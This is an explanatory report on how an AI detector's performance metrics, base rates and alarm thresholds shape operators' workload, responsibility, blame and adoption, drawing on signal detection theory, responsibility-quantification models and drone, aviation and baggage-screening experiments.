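# How AI performance metrics shape operator workload, blame and adoption

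## What a performance figure tells the person using the system

A performance metric measures how often an AI system gives correct outputs, or how often it makes a particular kind of mistake. Developers use metrics to compare systems and to decide when one is ready for release. Metrics also affect the people who later work with the system. A baggage scanner that flags one bag in twenty gives its officers far more to search than one that flags one in a thousand, and the officers learn from experience how seriously to take its flags. When a weapon gets through, investigators ask whether the scanner flagged the bag and what the officer did next. If searches make the queues too long, the airport may switch the scanner off.

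The simplest decision aids have two outputs, an alarm or silence. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, call them the most widely used decision aids, with examples in cockpits, industrial control rooms, vehicles and medical equipment. A coding agent that either asks permission to run a command or runs it without asking works the same way.

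### Operators and developers

In this report, an operator is a person who supervises an AI system or acts on its output, such as the officer at the scanner, the radiologist, the safety driver in a self-driving test car, or the programmer who approves an agent's commands. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses "operator" as a collective name for providers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and deployers. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority. The Act mentions operators in this report's sense only as people assigned to human oversight, on the Commission's *Article 14* page. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "operator" for those who build on its platform.

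A developer tests a system on examples whose answers are already known, to find out how often its output matches them. An officer at a checkpoint has only the output, and when a light comes on above a bag, the officer wants to know how likely it is that the bag holds a weapon. These two fractions can be far apart. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mismatch. Machine learning evaluations mostly compare models with one another, but a decision to deploy a model in a high-risk setting needs evidence about how it will perform there.

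### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Suppose that 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 1% of them, 100 bags, contain a threat. The detector flags 95% of the bags with a threat and 5% of the harmless ones. (The example adapts one with which Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, introduce an experiment on threat detection.) Each bag then ends in one of four ways:

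- a hit, when the detector flags a bag that contains a threat: 95 bags
- a miss, when it stays silent about a threat: 5 bags
- a false alarm, when it flags a harmless bag: 495 bags
- a correct silence, when it lets a harmless bag pass: 9,405 bags

Every commonly used rate is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by a total, and its meaning depends on which total is used.

Developers usually calculate separate rates for bags that contain threats and bags that don't. The hit rate is hits divided by all threats, 95 out of 100, or 95%. Doctors call this sensitivity, and machine learning researchers call it recall. The false alarm rate is false alarms divided by all harmless bags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Medical papers tend to report specificity instead, which is the share of harmless cases that the test correctly passes, here 95%.

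The rates useful to the officer are calculated separately for the detector's alarms and its silences. The detector raised 590 alarms, of which 95 were correct, so its positive predictive value (precision, in machine learning) is 95/590, or about 16%. Its false discovery rate, the share of alarms that were wrong, is therefore about 84%. The detector stayed silent 9,410 times and was wrong 5 of those times, so its false omission rate is about 0.05%.

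Accuracy, the figure most likely to appear in an advertisement, is the share of all outputs that are correct. The detector produced 95 hits and 9,405 correct silences out of 10,000 outputs, so its accuracy is 95%. This is consistent with 84% of its alarms being wrong and 99.95% of its silences being right.

Accuracy is the least useful of these numbers to the officer. An unplugged detector would never raise an alarm, yet its accuracy would rise to 99%, because 99% of the bags are harmless. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population. Google's machine learning course advises developers not to use accuracy when one class is much more common than the other.

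The alarms are useful even though 84% of them are false. An alarm raises the chance of a threat from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, and the officer can find 95 of the 100 threats by searching 590 bags instead of 10,000. Du and colleagues infer from the 16% that, payoffs aside, the officer need open only 16 of every 100 flagged bags. That goes too far, since the officer cannot tell which 16 without opening the rest. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged bags in which a search should find a threat. Whether a 16% chance justifies a search depends on the consequences of missing a weapon, and at an airport it plainly does.

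### Why the base rate matters so much

The base rate is how common real cases are among everything the system examines, here 1%. Harmless bags outnumber threats by 99 to 1, so a small share of them still amounts to far more bags than a large share of the threats. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

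This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to work out mentally using odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by *h*/*f*, which for this detector is 95/5, or 19. At a base rate of 1%, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%. At a base rate of 10%, it raises them from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 68%.

| Per 10,000 bags | How to work it out | 1% contain a threat | 10% contain a threat |
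|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | | 95 | 950 |
| Misses | | 5 | 50 |
| False alarms | | 495 | 450 |
| Correct silences | | 9,405 | 8,550 |
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 95% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences) | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct silences) / all bags | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 16% | 68% |
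| False discovery rate | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 84% | 32% |
| False omission rate | misses / (misses + correct silences) | 0.05% | 0.58% |

The detector and the three figures a developer would normally quote are the same in both columns. What changes for the officer is how far to trust each result. In the second column, most alarms are correct, but a threat is about eleven times more likely to be present when no alarm sounds than it was in the first.

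Real base rates can be far below 1%. The US airport security agency, TSA (2025), reported that its officers intercepted 7.4 firearms per million passengers in 2024. This figure is only a rough guide, because it counts passengers rather than bags and leaves out any guns the officers missed. At that rate, if the detector from the example screened each passenger once, for firearms only, it would produce about 7 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones per million passengers, so roughly one alarm in 7,000 would be correct.

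The base rate also explains how an honest test can produce a misleading precision figure. Rare cases are hard to collect, so a developer might reasonably test the detector on a set in which half the bags contain a threat. On that set, 95% of its alarms are correct. The developer could print "precision: 95%" in the brochure, and the officers who bought the machine would find that five alarms in six were false. Hit rates and false alarm rates are more likely to hold outside the test, since neither depends on how many threats there are. They still depend on what the threats and the harmless bags look like. A detector trained on handguns may have a much lower hit rate for ceramic knives, which is one reason Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues insist on test data that resemble the data in actual use.

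Hit rates and false alarm rates are also the easiest figures to get, because calculating them doesn't require a base rate. Du and colleagues observe that in medicine and airport security these rates are often available when predictive values are not. An operator who has only the hit rate must find the base rate elsewhere and do the multiplication. It is easy to skip both steps and misread "flags 95% of threats" as "95% of flags are threats".

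The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers its level of accuracy, "including its metrics", and any information they need to interpret the output, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe which metrics. The deployer is often an organisation, so the person using the system sees a figure only if the organisation passes it on.

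### The threshold

A detector of this sort usually gives each bag a score, higher for bags that look more like a threat, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. A threshold could prevent all errors only if every threat scored higher than every harmless bag, and in practice the two groups overlap. A hair dryer packed at an odd angle may score higher than a well-hidden pistol, and then no threshold classifies both correctly.

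Lowering the threshold therefore catches more threats but also flags more hair dryers, and raising it does the reverse.

Signal detection theory, the mathematical framework that Douer and Meyer use for such systems, makes it possible to say how steep the exchange is. It describes the quality of a detector by a number called *d′* ("d prime"), the distance between the average score of a threat and the average score of a harmless item, measured in standard deviations. In the basic version of the theory the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. On that assumption the detector in the example has a *d′* of about 3.3, and its results at other thresholds follow by calculation. At a base rate of 1%:

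| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 1,660 | 6% | 83.4% |
| Middle (the example) | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 95.0% |
| High | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% | 98.8% |

All three rows describe the same detector, with the same *d′*. Changing a setting can make it miss more or raise more false alarms, so it would be wrong to describe the detector itself as prone to one error or the other. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer has to build a detector that separates the two groups better.

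The figures in the accuracy column rise as misses go from 1 to 17 because, at a low base rate, there are many more false alarms to remove than threats to miss. A developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy would end up with the quiet version of the machine, perhaps without having decided that fewer alarms were better.

In discussions of regulation, "threshold" can also mean the level of performance at which a system is good enough to deploy, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call an "acceptance threshold". It is used to judge the whole system, whereas the alarm threshold is a setting within the system.

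### What operators do, and what others make of it

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no action when the system is silent. An officer who complies leaves the current task and opens the bag, while one who relies on the system's silence attends to something else. The positive predictive value bears on compliance and the false omission rate on reliance, so an officer may have good reason to rely on a detector's silences while doubting its alarms. Researchers do not all count compliance the same way. For Du and colleagues, an operator who checks for a threat before reporting it has not complied, because the report no longer rests on the alarm alone.

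An operator overrides a system by deciding against its output, for example by clearing a bag that the detector flagged or opening one that it passed. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse the systems' output.

Workload is the checking, deciding and switching between tasks that a system requires. According to *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), psychologists have no agreed definition of mental workload. The paper groups the ways of measuring it into self-report, task performance and physiological signals. Time is a cruder measure but easy to apply. At two minutes per search, the 590 alarms in the example take about 20 hours, including 16 and a half spent on harmless bags. The low threshold finds four more threats, but the searches take about 59 hours.

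In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish two kinds of responsibility that people often confuse. Role responsibility is the duties that an operator formally holds and must answer for. Causal responsibility is the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. An officer whose job is to judge every bag, but who opens exactly those that the detector flags, has all of the role responsibility for choosing which bags to open and almost none of the causal responsibility.

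Blame is other people's judgement that the operator is at fault, and liability is its legal form. Douer and Meyer note that much of the psychological literature treats causal responsibility as a precondition for blame. They add that the law may still hold operators fully responsible for harm they had little power to prevent.

Adoption is the decision to start using a system, keep using it or drop it. Organisations make that decision when they sign or cancel a contract, and individual operators make it when they mute an alarm or stop responding to it. An airport can keep paying for a scanner long after its officers have stopped relying on it.

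## Formal models of checking work and the operator's share of a decision

Researchers model checking work as detection in two stages. The system first reports yes or no on an item, such as a bag at a security checkpoint, and the operator then combines that report with their own evidence, such as the bag's X-ray image. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, call this a tandem structure. The model gives a rule for which bags to open, based on the detector's error rates and the seriousness of each kind of mistake. Douer and Meyer have built on it to estimate how much of the final decision comes from the operator.

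### Which alarms deserve a check

The officer's own evidence enters the model as a likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the officer would be to see this image if the bag held a threat than if it were harmless. A vague shape that turns up equally often in both kinds of bag has a ratio of 1, and the clear outline of a pistol might have a ratio in the thousands. An operator who wants the best average result should act when the ratio is higher than a criterion, β, for which Douer and Meyer give the formula

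β = ((1 − P) / P) × (V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)

- P is the probability of a threat before the officer looks, so (1 − P)/P is the odds against one.
- V_TN is the value of leaving a harmless bag closed, and V_FP the value of opening it. The difference is the cost of a needless search.
- V_TP is the value of opening a bag that holds a threat, and V_FN the value of leaving it closed. The difference is what a search saves when there is something to find.

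The formula comes from comparing expected costs. Opening the bag is worthwhile when the chance of a threat, multiplied by what a search would save if there is one, exceeds the chance of a harmless bag multiplied by the cost of a needless search.

The detector's output changes P. In the baggage example, an alarm lowers the odds against a threat from 99:1 to about 5:1. Silence is 19 times as likely for a harmless bag as for one with a threat, so it raises the odds from 99:1 to 1,881:1. The officer should therefore use a lenient criterion after an alarm and a strict one after silence. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best gap between the two criteria depends only on the quality of the detector, not on how well the officer spots threats.

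Suppose that a search costs one unit, whatever the officer finds, and that a missed threat costs 1,000.

| What the detector reports | Odds against a threat | β | Expected cost of leaving the bag closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 99:1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Alarm | 5.2:1 | 0.005 | 161 |
| Silence | 1,881:1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

After an alarm, leaving the bag closed has an expected loss of 161 units, compared with one unit for opening it. The officer should therefore open every flagged bag unless its image would be more than about 190 times as likely if the bag were harmless as if it held a threat. With a positive predictive value of 16%, officers open 6.2 flagged bags for each threat they find, so ignoring the alarms would be justified only if a missed threat were less than about six times as bad as a search.

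With misses and searches weighted this way, an officer with no detector should open nearly every bag, since leaving even an unremarkable one closed carries an expected loss equal to ten searches. The detector helps by raising no alarm on 9,410 bags, which lets the officer leave most bags unopened.

The answer changes with the base rate. If the base rate were the rate at which American officers intercept guns, about one in 7,000 of this detector's alarms would be correct. A search would then be worthwhile only if missing a gun did more harm than 7,000 searches. Deciding whether to search therefore requires at least a rough estimate of the harm from a missed gun, as well as the share of alarms that are false.

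People often check when they can. Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* cites earlier experiments in which participants cross-checked most alarms from systems with a low positive predictive value instead of ignoring them.

However, the rule judges each bag separately and doesn't account for limited search time. If all 590 alarms come in one eight-hour shift, an officer who needs two minutes per search can open 240 of the bags. The officer would find about 39 of the 95 flagged threats by choosing bags at random. Under the formula, all 590 bags should be searched, but 350 won't be. When time is limited, each search has to be weighed against whatever else the officer could do in those two minutes, which may include opening a more suspicious bag. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that their model leaves out workload. They add that the omission can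 also make an aid look worse than it is, since a mediocre detector may still be worth having if it spares the operator a lot of watching. Models for setting review thresholds include the operator's time.

### How much a second detector adds

If two detectors pick up different information, combining them should beat either one alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the gain for an ideal operator using *d′*, which measures how well a detector separates threats from harmless items. When the operator and the system each have a *d′* of 1, their best combined *d′* is about 1.3. If the system's *d′* is 0.5, the same operator reaches only 1.08 with its help. If the system's *d′* is 2, the pair reach 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. The gain is greatest when the two are about equally good.

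These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that, for a given kind of bag, the operator's evidence is unrelated to the system's. An officer who looks at the same X-ray image as the detector will tend to make some of the same mistakes. Both may well mistake the same hair dryer for a pistol, for example. The second look is then worth less than the formula implies.

The calculation also assumes an operator who knows the system's error rates and gives its output the right weight. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people adjusted too little. They underweighted good aids and kept responding to aids whose output was unrelated to the truth. An operator who gives a weak aid too much weight can do worse than with no aid, and one who second-guesses a very good aid can do worse than the aid would alone.

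### The operator's share as a number

If the better detector does nearly all the work, it is fair to ask what the person contributes. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, gives an answer between 0 and 1. It is based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an action X with several possible values, each with probability p, the entropy is

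H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has 0.08 bits, because its result is hardly ever a surprise, and a two-headed coin has none.

Let X be the operator's action and Y the system's output. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action, on average, for someone who already knows the output. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. Douer and Meyer define the operator's causal responsibility as

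responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose a system raises an alarm on half of all trials, and the operator agrees with it 90% of the time, whether it alarms or stays silent. The operator then also acts on half the trials, so the uncertainty about the operator's action, H(X), is 1 bit. Someone who knows the system's output can predict the action with 90% confidence, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. Dividing this by H(X) gives a responsibility of 0.47. At 99% agreement, responsibility drops to 0.08.

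| How often the operator agrees | Responsibility, alarms on half of trials | Responsibility, alarms on 5.9% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the baggage detector's alarm rate. At that rate most bags stay closed, so the officer's actions are fairly predictable even without knowing the detector's output. The same rate of disagreement therefore makes up a larger share of the uncertainty about those actions, which means the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the score.

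The choice of X matters even more. Suppose an officer opens exactly the bags that the detector flags, finds every weapon in them and confiscates it. The officer scores 0 if X is "open the bag", but just under 0.5 if X is "confiscate something". The second score is higher because an alarm leaves plenty of doubt about what is inside, and only the search resolves it. A ResQu score for a job is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with the decision it refers to.

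Designers can also use the model to predict an operator's responsibility before a system exists, by assuming an ideal operator. Douer and Meyer did this for a weapon that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to fire to a human, an arrangement that complied with American and British policy when they wrote. They assumed that one object in five was a real target. The operator's responsibility fell below 20% once the system's *d′* was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero at three times. When the two had the same *d′*, the operator's responsibility was 40–60% if that value was high and 60–80% if it was low.

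The operator's share of a decision rises when the operator and the system's designers have different values. An operator who thinks a wrongful strike is far worse than the designers did will follow the system less, even when the system is much better at detection. In one case, a more than tenfold difference between the two criteria raised the operator's responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

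Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much effect on the outcome. This follows from their assumptions, and in laboratory tests the predictions correlated strongly with what participants did. The ideal operator is needed only to predict the score. Anyone with a long enough record of outputs and actions can calculate it directly. The record must cover a period when neither party changed, but people tire and learn. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, model decisions that unfold over time. They found that the operator's responsibility is sensitive to changes in detection ability, such as those caused by fatigue, and they call this effect a "Responsibility Cliff".

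### Judging a single decision

A long-run average is little help to an inquiry, which usually concerns one event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its internal risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned over it. Fraud systems produce many false alarms, so whether staff were wrong to disregard this warning depends on how reliable the warnings were and what else the staff knew.

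The paper offers two measures for such cases. One is the operator's share of the information behind the decision. It starts from three estimates of the probability of a threat: from the system's output alone, from the operator's own evidence alone, and from both combined. The further the combined estimate lies from the system's, compared with its distance from the operator's, the larger the operator's share. (The paper measures this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.)

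The other measure, how reasonable the action was, compares the expected value of the operator's action with that of the best available action. It equals 1 if the operator chose the best one.

In the paper's worked case, the system is somewhat better than the operator at detecting signals, with a *d′* of 2.0 against 1.5, and one item in five is a real signal. The system reports a signal, which alone puts the probability of a signal at 72%. The operator has seen evidence that points strongly the other way, which alone puts the probability at 1%. Combining the two properly gives 8%. The operator overrides the system, but the item turns out to be a signal.

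By the first measure, the operator supplied 79% of the information. By the second, the override was entirely reasonable, even though it turned out to be wrong. A correct decision earned 10 points, a false alarm lost 10 and a miss lost 20. Rejecting the item would be wrong 8% of the time, so it had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for accepting it.

Separating the quality of a decision from its result is useful because an investigator who knows how a case ended can easily forget that the operator didn't. But the calculation requires the operator's evidence as a number, which a checkpoint's records won't usually contain. The information share also describes an operator who combined everything perfectly, so it shows what the operator's evidence should have contributed, regardless of how the operator actually reasoned. Douer and Meyer explain how the calculation would work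 for UBS but give no figures.

The reasonableness score also has a technical weakness. It is e raised to the power of the difference in expected value, so it depends on the units used for the payoffs. In the worked case the difference is 16 points, and accepting the item would have scored practically zero. In units a hundred times larger, the difference would be 0.16 and accepting would score 0.85. Only the score of the best action, which is always 1, does not change with the units.

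### Influence and responsibility

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind ResQu as measuring how much of the outcome depends on variability that the human introduces. That description is fair, but variability is an odd measure of responsibility, since an operator who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1. An operator who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0, because the system's output still completely determines the action.

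A high ResQu score therefore does not show that oversight is good. Douer and Meyer propose ResQu as a measure of "meaningful human control" on the premise that such control requires some causal responsibility. That premise is plausible, but making a high score the target would be perverse, because an organisation could raise its operators' scores by buying a worse detector or encouraging arbitrary overrides.

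The more troubling case is the operator who checks carefully and agrees with the detector every time. Suppose two officers follow the detector on every bag, but one studies each image for a minute and the other never looks up. Both score zero because their actions are the same. The score doesn't count the careful officer's checks, which may have taken the whole shift.

This is partly defensible. If the careful officer's evidence never changed a decision, the outcomes would have been the same without it, and a manager deciding whether to keep paying for the checks would want to know that. But the careful officer would probably notice if the detector broke down, and a score calculated from a period without breakdowns does not measure that benefit.

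A short record is weak evidence. After 100 agreements in a row, a true disagreement rate of nearly 3% is still plausible. If alarms occur on half the trials, that rate corresponds to an operator responsibility of up to about 0.19.

Other definitions give the careful officer the opposite score. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's action to make the difference. Someone who votes with the majority in a 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. An officer who has the final say and doesn't open a bag with a gun in it also has a responsibility of 1, however faithfully the officer followed the detector, because opening the bag would have been enough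 to find the gun. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) similarly tests whether the person had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome.

Douer and Meyer object that Chockler and Halpern's counterfactual measure applies to a known set of actions after the fact, whereas a designer needs an average over events that haven't happened yet. The objection is sound, but the two methods also differ in what they measure. ResQu estimates how much the operator's presence changes the pattern of decisions. The counterfactual measure is about whether this operator could have changed this outcome, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask who was responsible. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites some evidence for this, from experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's account predicted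 people's allocations of responsibility better than competing models did.

Neither number measures blame. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, an officer who trusted a silence that is wrong about once in 1,900 times could have full responsibility for a missed gun and very little blame. George and colleagues would also consider what motivated the person to act. A log showing that the officer studied the image would help settle these questions, but as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues, a record of who contributed what is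 evidence for a decision about accountability and cannot replace that decision.

All of these scores also leave out whoever set the threshold. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) include that person in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider systems that decide confident cases alone and flag uncertain ones for a human, and they ask whether a human working without the system would have made the same mistake. If not, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging. If the human would have erred anyway and the system flagged the case, they assign it to the human. That last rule is hard to accept, since it holds people responsible for errors that the paper defines as beyond the abilities of both human and machine. Their treatment of unflagged errors is more convincing. When a detector lets through a gun that an unaided officer would have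 caught, the person who chose the threshold contributed more to the miss than the officer, who never saw an alarm.

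## Simulator experiments on false alarms and misses

If operators judge a detector's alarms and its silences separately, false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance, while misses should do the reverse. False alarms should also make an officer slower to act on alarms, and misses should make the officer keep studying the bags the detector passed, which takes attention away from other work.

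Psychologists have tested these predictions in simulators, usually by giving people two tasks at once and an unreliable aid for one of them. False alarms have often done more damage than the theory predicts, but in one pair of experiments pilots did better with an aid that produced more of them.

### Drone experiments

*Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants. Participants flew a simulated drone along a series of mission legs, searched for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure, but it sometimes raised false alarms or missed failures. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that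 compliance and reliance were relatively independent, although they also found hints that false alarms reduced both.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used a similar simulation and tracked where 39 student pilots looked. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that made three false alarms and one miss, and one had an aid that made three misses and one false alarm. "Busy" in the table means the failure happened while the pilot was inspecting a target.

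| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Hidden ground targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

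Most of these results fit the theory. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges within four seconds of an alert, as fast as pilots with a perfect aid. When the aid was silent, however, they watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid did, and they seem to have found fewer ground targets, though that difference was not statistically significant. Pilots whose aid gave mostly false alarms were slow to look at the gauges when it sounded. They then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group before responding.

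When pilots were busy, those with either unreliable aid detected far fewer failures than those with no aid. Both aids were only 60% reliable, and Wickens and Dixon had estimated elsewhere that an aid stops being useful below about 70%.

The gaze data for the false-alarm group fit the theory less well. These pilots had an aid that caught nearly every failure, yet they watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the whole system, but the aid had also missed one failure, which justified a little extra watching.

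### False alarms that reduced reliance too

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley; technical report 2006, journal article 2007) removed this ambiguity by testing an aid that was prone to false alarms but never missed. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to add the thousands shown by a bar to the hundreds shown by a needle, then compare the total with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

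The gauge left its safe range on half of the 80 trials. Each unreliable aid was right on 48 trials and wrong on 32, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 80 trials | none | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences that were wrong | | 0% | 0% | 44% |
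| How well students detected failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

To test whether compliance and reliance were separate, the experimenters measured how well the students tracked the ball in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did not need to watch the gauge then, because the aid would sound if anything went wrong, and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect. If false alarms affected only compliance, these students should have tracked as well as those with a perfect aid. Instead, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 131 or less in the perfect-aid and no-aid groups, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

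Misses had no such double effect. When the miss-prone aid did sound, students responded in 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.41 for the perfect aid.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. That conclusion rests mainly on the gauge task, where the false-alarm group was slower and less accurate. In the tracking task, the false-alarm group had an error of 243 and the miss-prone group 182, but the difference was not statistically significant.

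The students' reduced reliance on the false-alarm-prone aid also showed in their attention, but hardly at all in their decisions. When that aid was correctly silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid, but they watched more to reach the same answers. An organisation that recorded only its operators' decisions would not see that extra work.

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. The false-alarm-prone aid interrupted students on 72 trials, far more than any other aid, and the interruptions themselves may have been disruptive. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may do more to convince people that an aid is generally unreliable. Finally, the students may have read the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, though Dixon and colleagues doubted this because the students responded slowly when the alarm came.

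Some of what looks like distrust of silence may have been preparation for the next alarm. An alarm came on nine trials in ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so it made sense to read a difficult gauge in advance. Slow responses don't rule this out, because 44% of the alarms were false and a careful student might well have read the gauge again after the alarm.

### Pilots who did better with more false alerts

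Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found a benefit from lowering the alert threshold. Student pilots did a joystick task that stood in for flying while they watched a display of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to identify those that would come within three nautical miles. An aid warned them of predicted conflicts.

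In the first experiment, the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alerts for every 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 new pilots, it made 4 misses and 16 false alerts. The second group's average tracking error was 245, compared with 274 for the first, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The second group was also much better at detecting conflicts (*d′* of 3.38, compared with 1.89). Responses to conflicts were slower in some conditions, which fits a mild loss of compliance.

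Wickens and Colcombe conclude that miss-prone alerts are harmful and that a low threshold is justified. But the aid they call miss-prone made equal numbers of both errors, so they never tested one that mostly missed. The lower threshold also let pilots trust the aid's silence much more while making its alerts only slightly less believable. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 78% to about 70%, while the share of silences that were wrong fell from 29% to between 14% and 18%, depending on which of the paper's two sets of counts one uses. By contrast, Dixon and colleagues' students had an aid whose alarms were right only 56% of the time.

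The improvement in detection is too large to be due to the aid alone. The aid's *d′* rose only from 1.33 to about 1.5. Even if pilots combined the aid's evidence ideally with independent evidence of their own, they would need a *d′* of about 3 without the aid to reach 3.38 with it. The second group must therefore have been much better at judging the traffic for themselves. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses helped, since a conflict becomes easier to recognise as the aircraft get closer, but they admit that part of the gain remains unexplained. With 12 pilots in each experiment, the second group may have been better at the task to begin with, although the two groups had similar flying experience.

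Each experiment also compared the two-state aid with a three-state version, which added a milder warning for aircraft that would pass just inside or just outside the three-mile limit. This warning was an amber border or a voice saying "traffic". In principle, pilots could attend to serious alerts at once and let milder ones wait. The third state did not improve detection overall, and in the first experiment it raised tracking error from 265 to 282. It did the most harm when the warning was visual. In the second experiment, it slowed responses to visual alerts only when the flying task was hard. One likely reason is that the milder warning appeared only in the cases that were hardest to judge, so it drew pilots' attention without making the decision easier.

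### Baggage screening

In Bartlett and McCarley (2018), *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, participants showed no tendency to agree more with an aid whose bias matched their own. They did a simulated baggage-screening task alone or with an aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms, and a points system encouraged them to be cautious, neutral or quick to report threats. A mismatch between the operator's caution and the aid's, such as a reluctant operator working with an aid that reports threats freely, is therefore a poor explanation for the dislike of false alarms.

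Professional screeners have more practice than students at dealing with false alarms. For *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 112 professional screeners at an international airport (the paper's highlights give 115) and analysed results from 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-ray images, with 15 seconds for each. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything it classified as a bomb. In every condition, it flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms.

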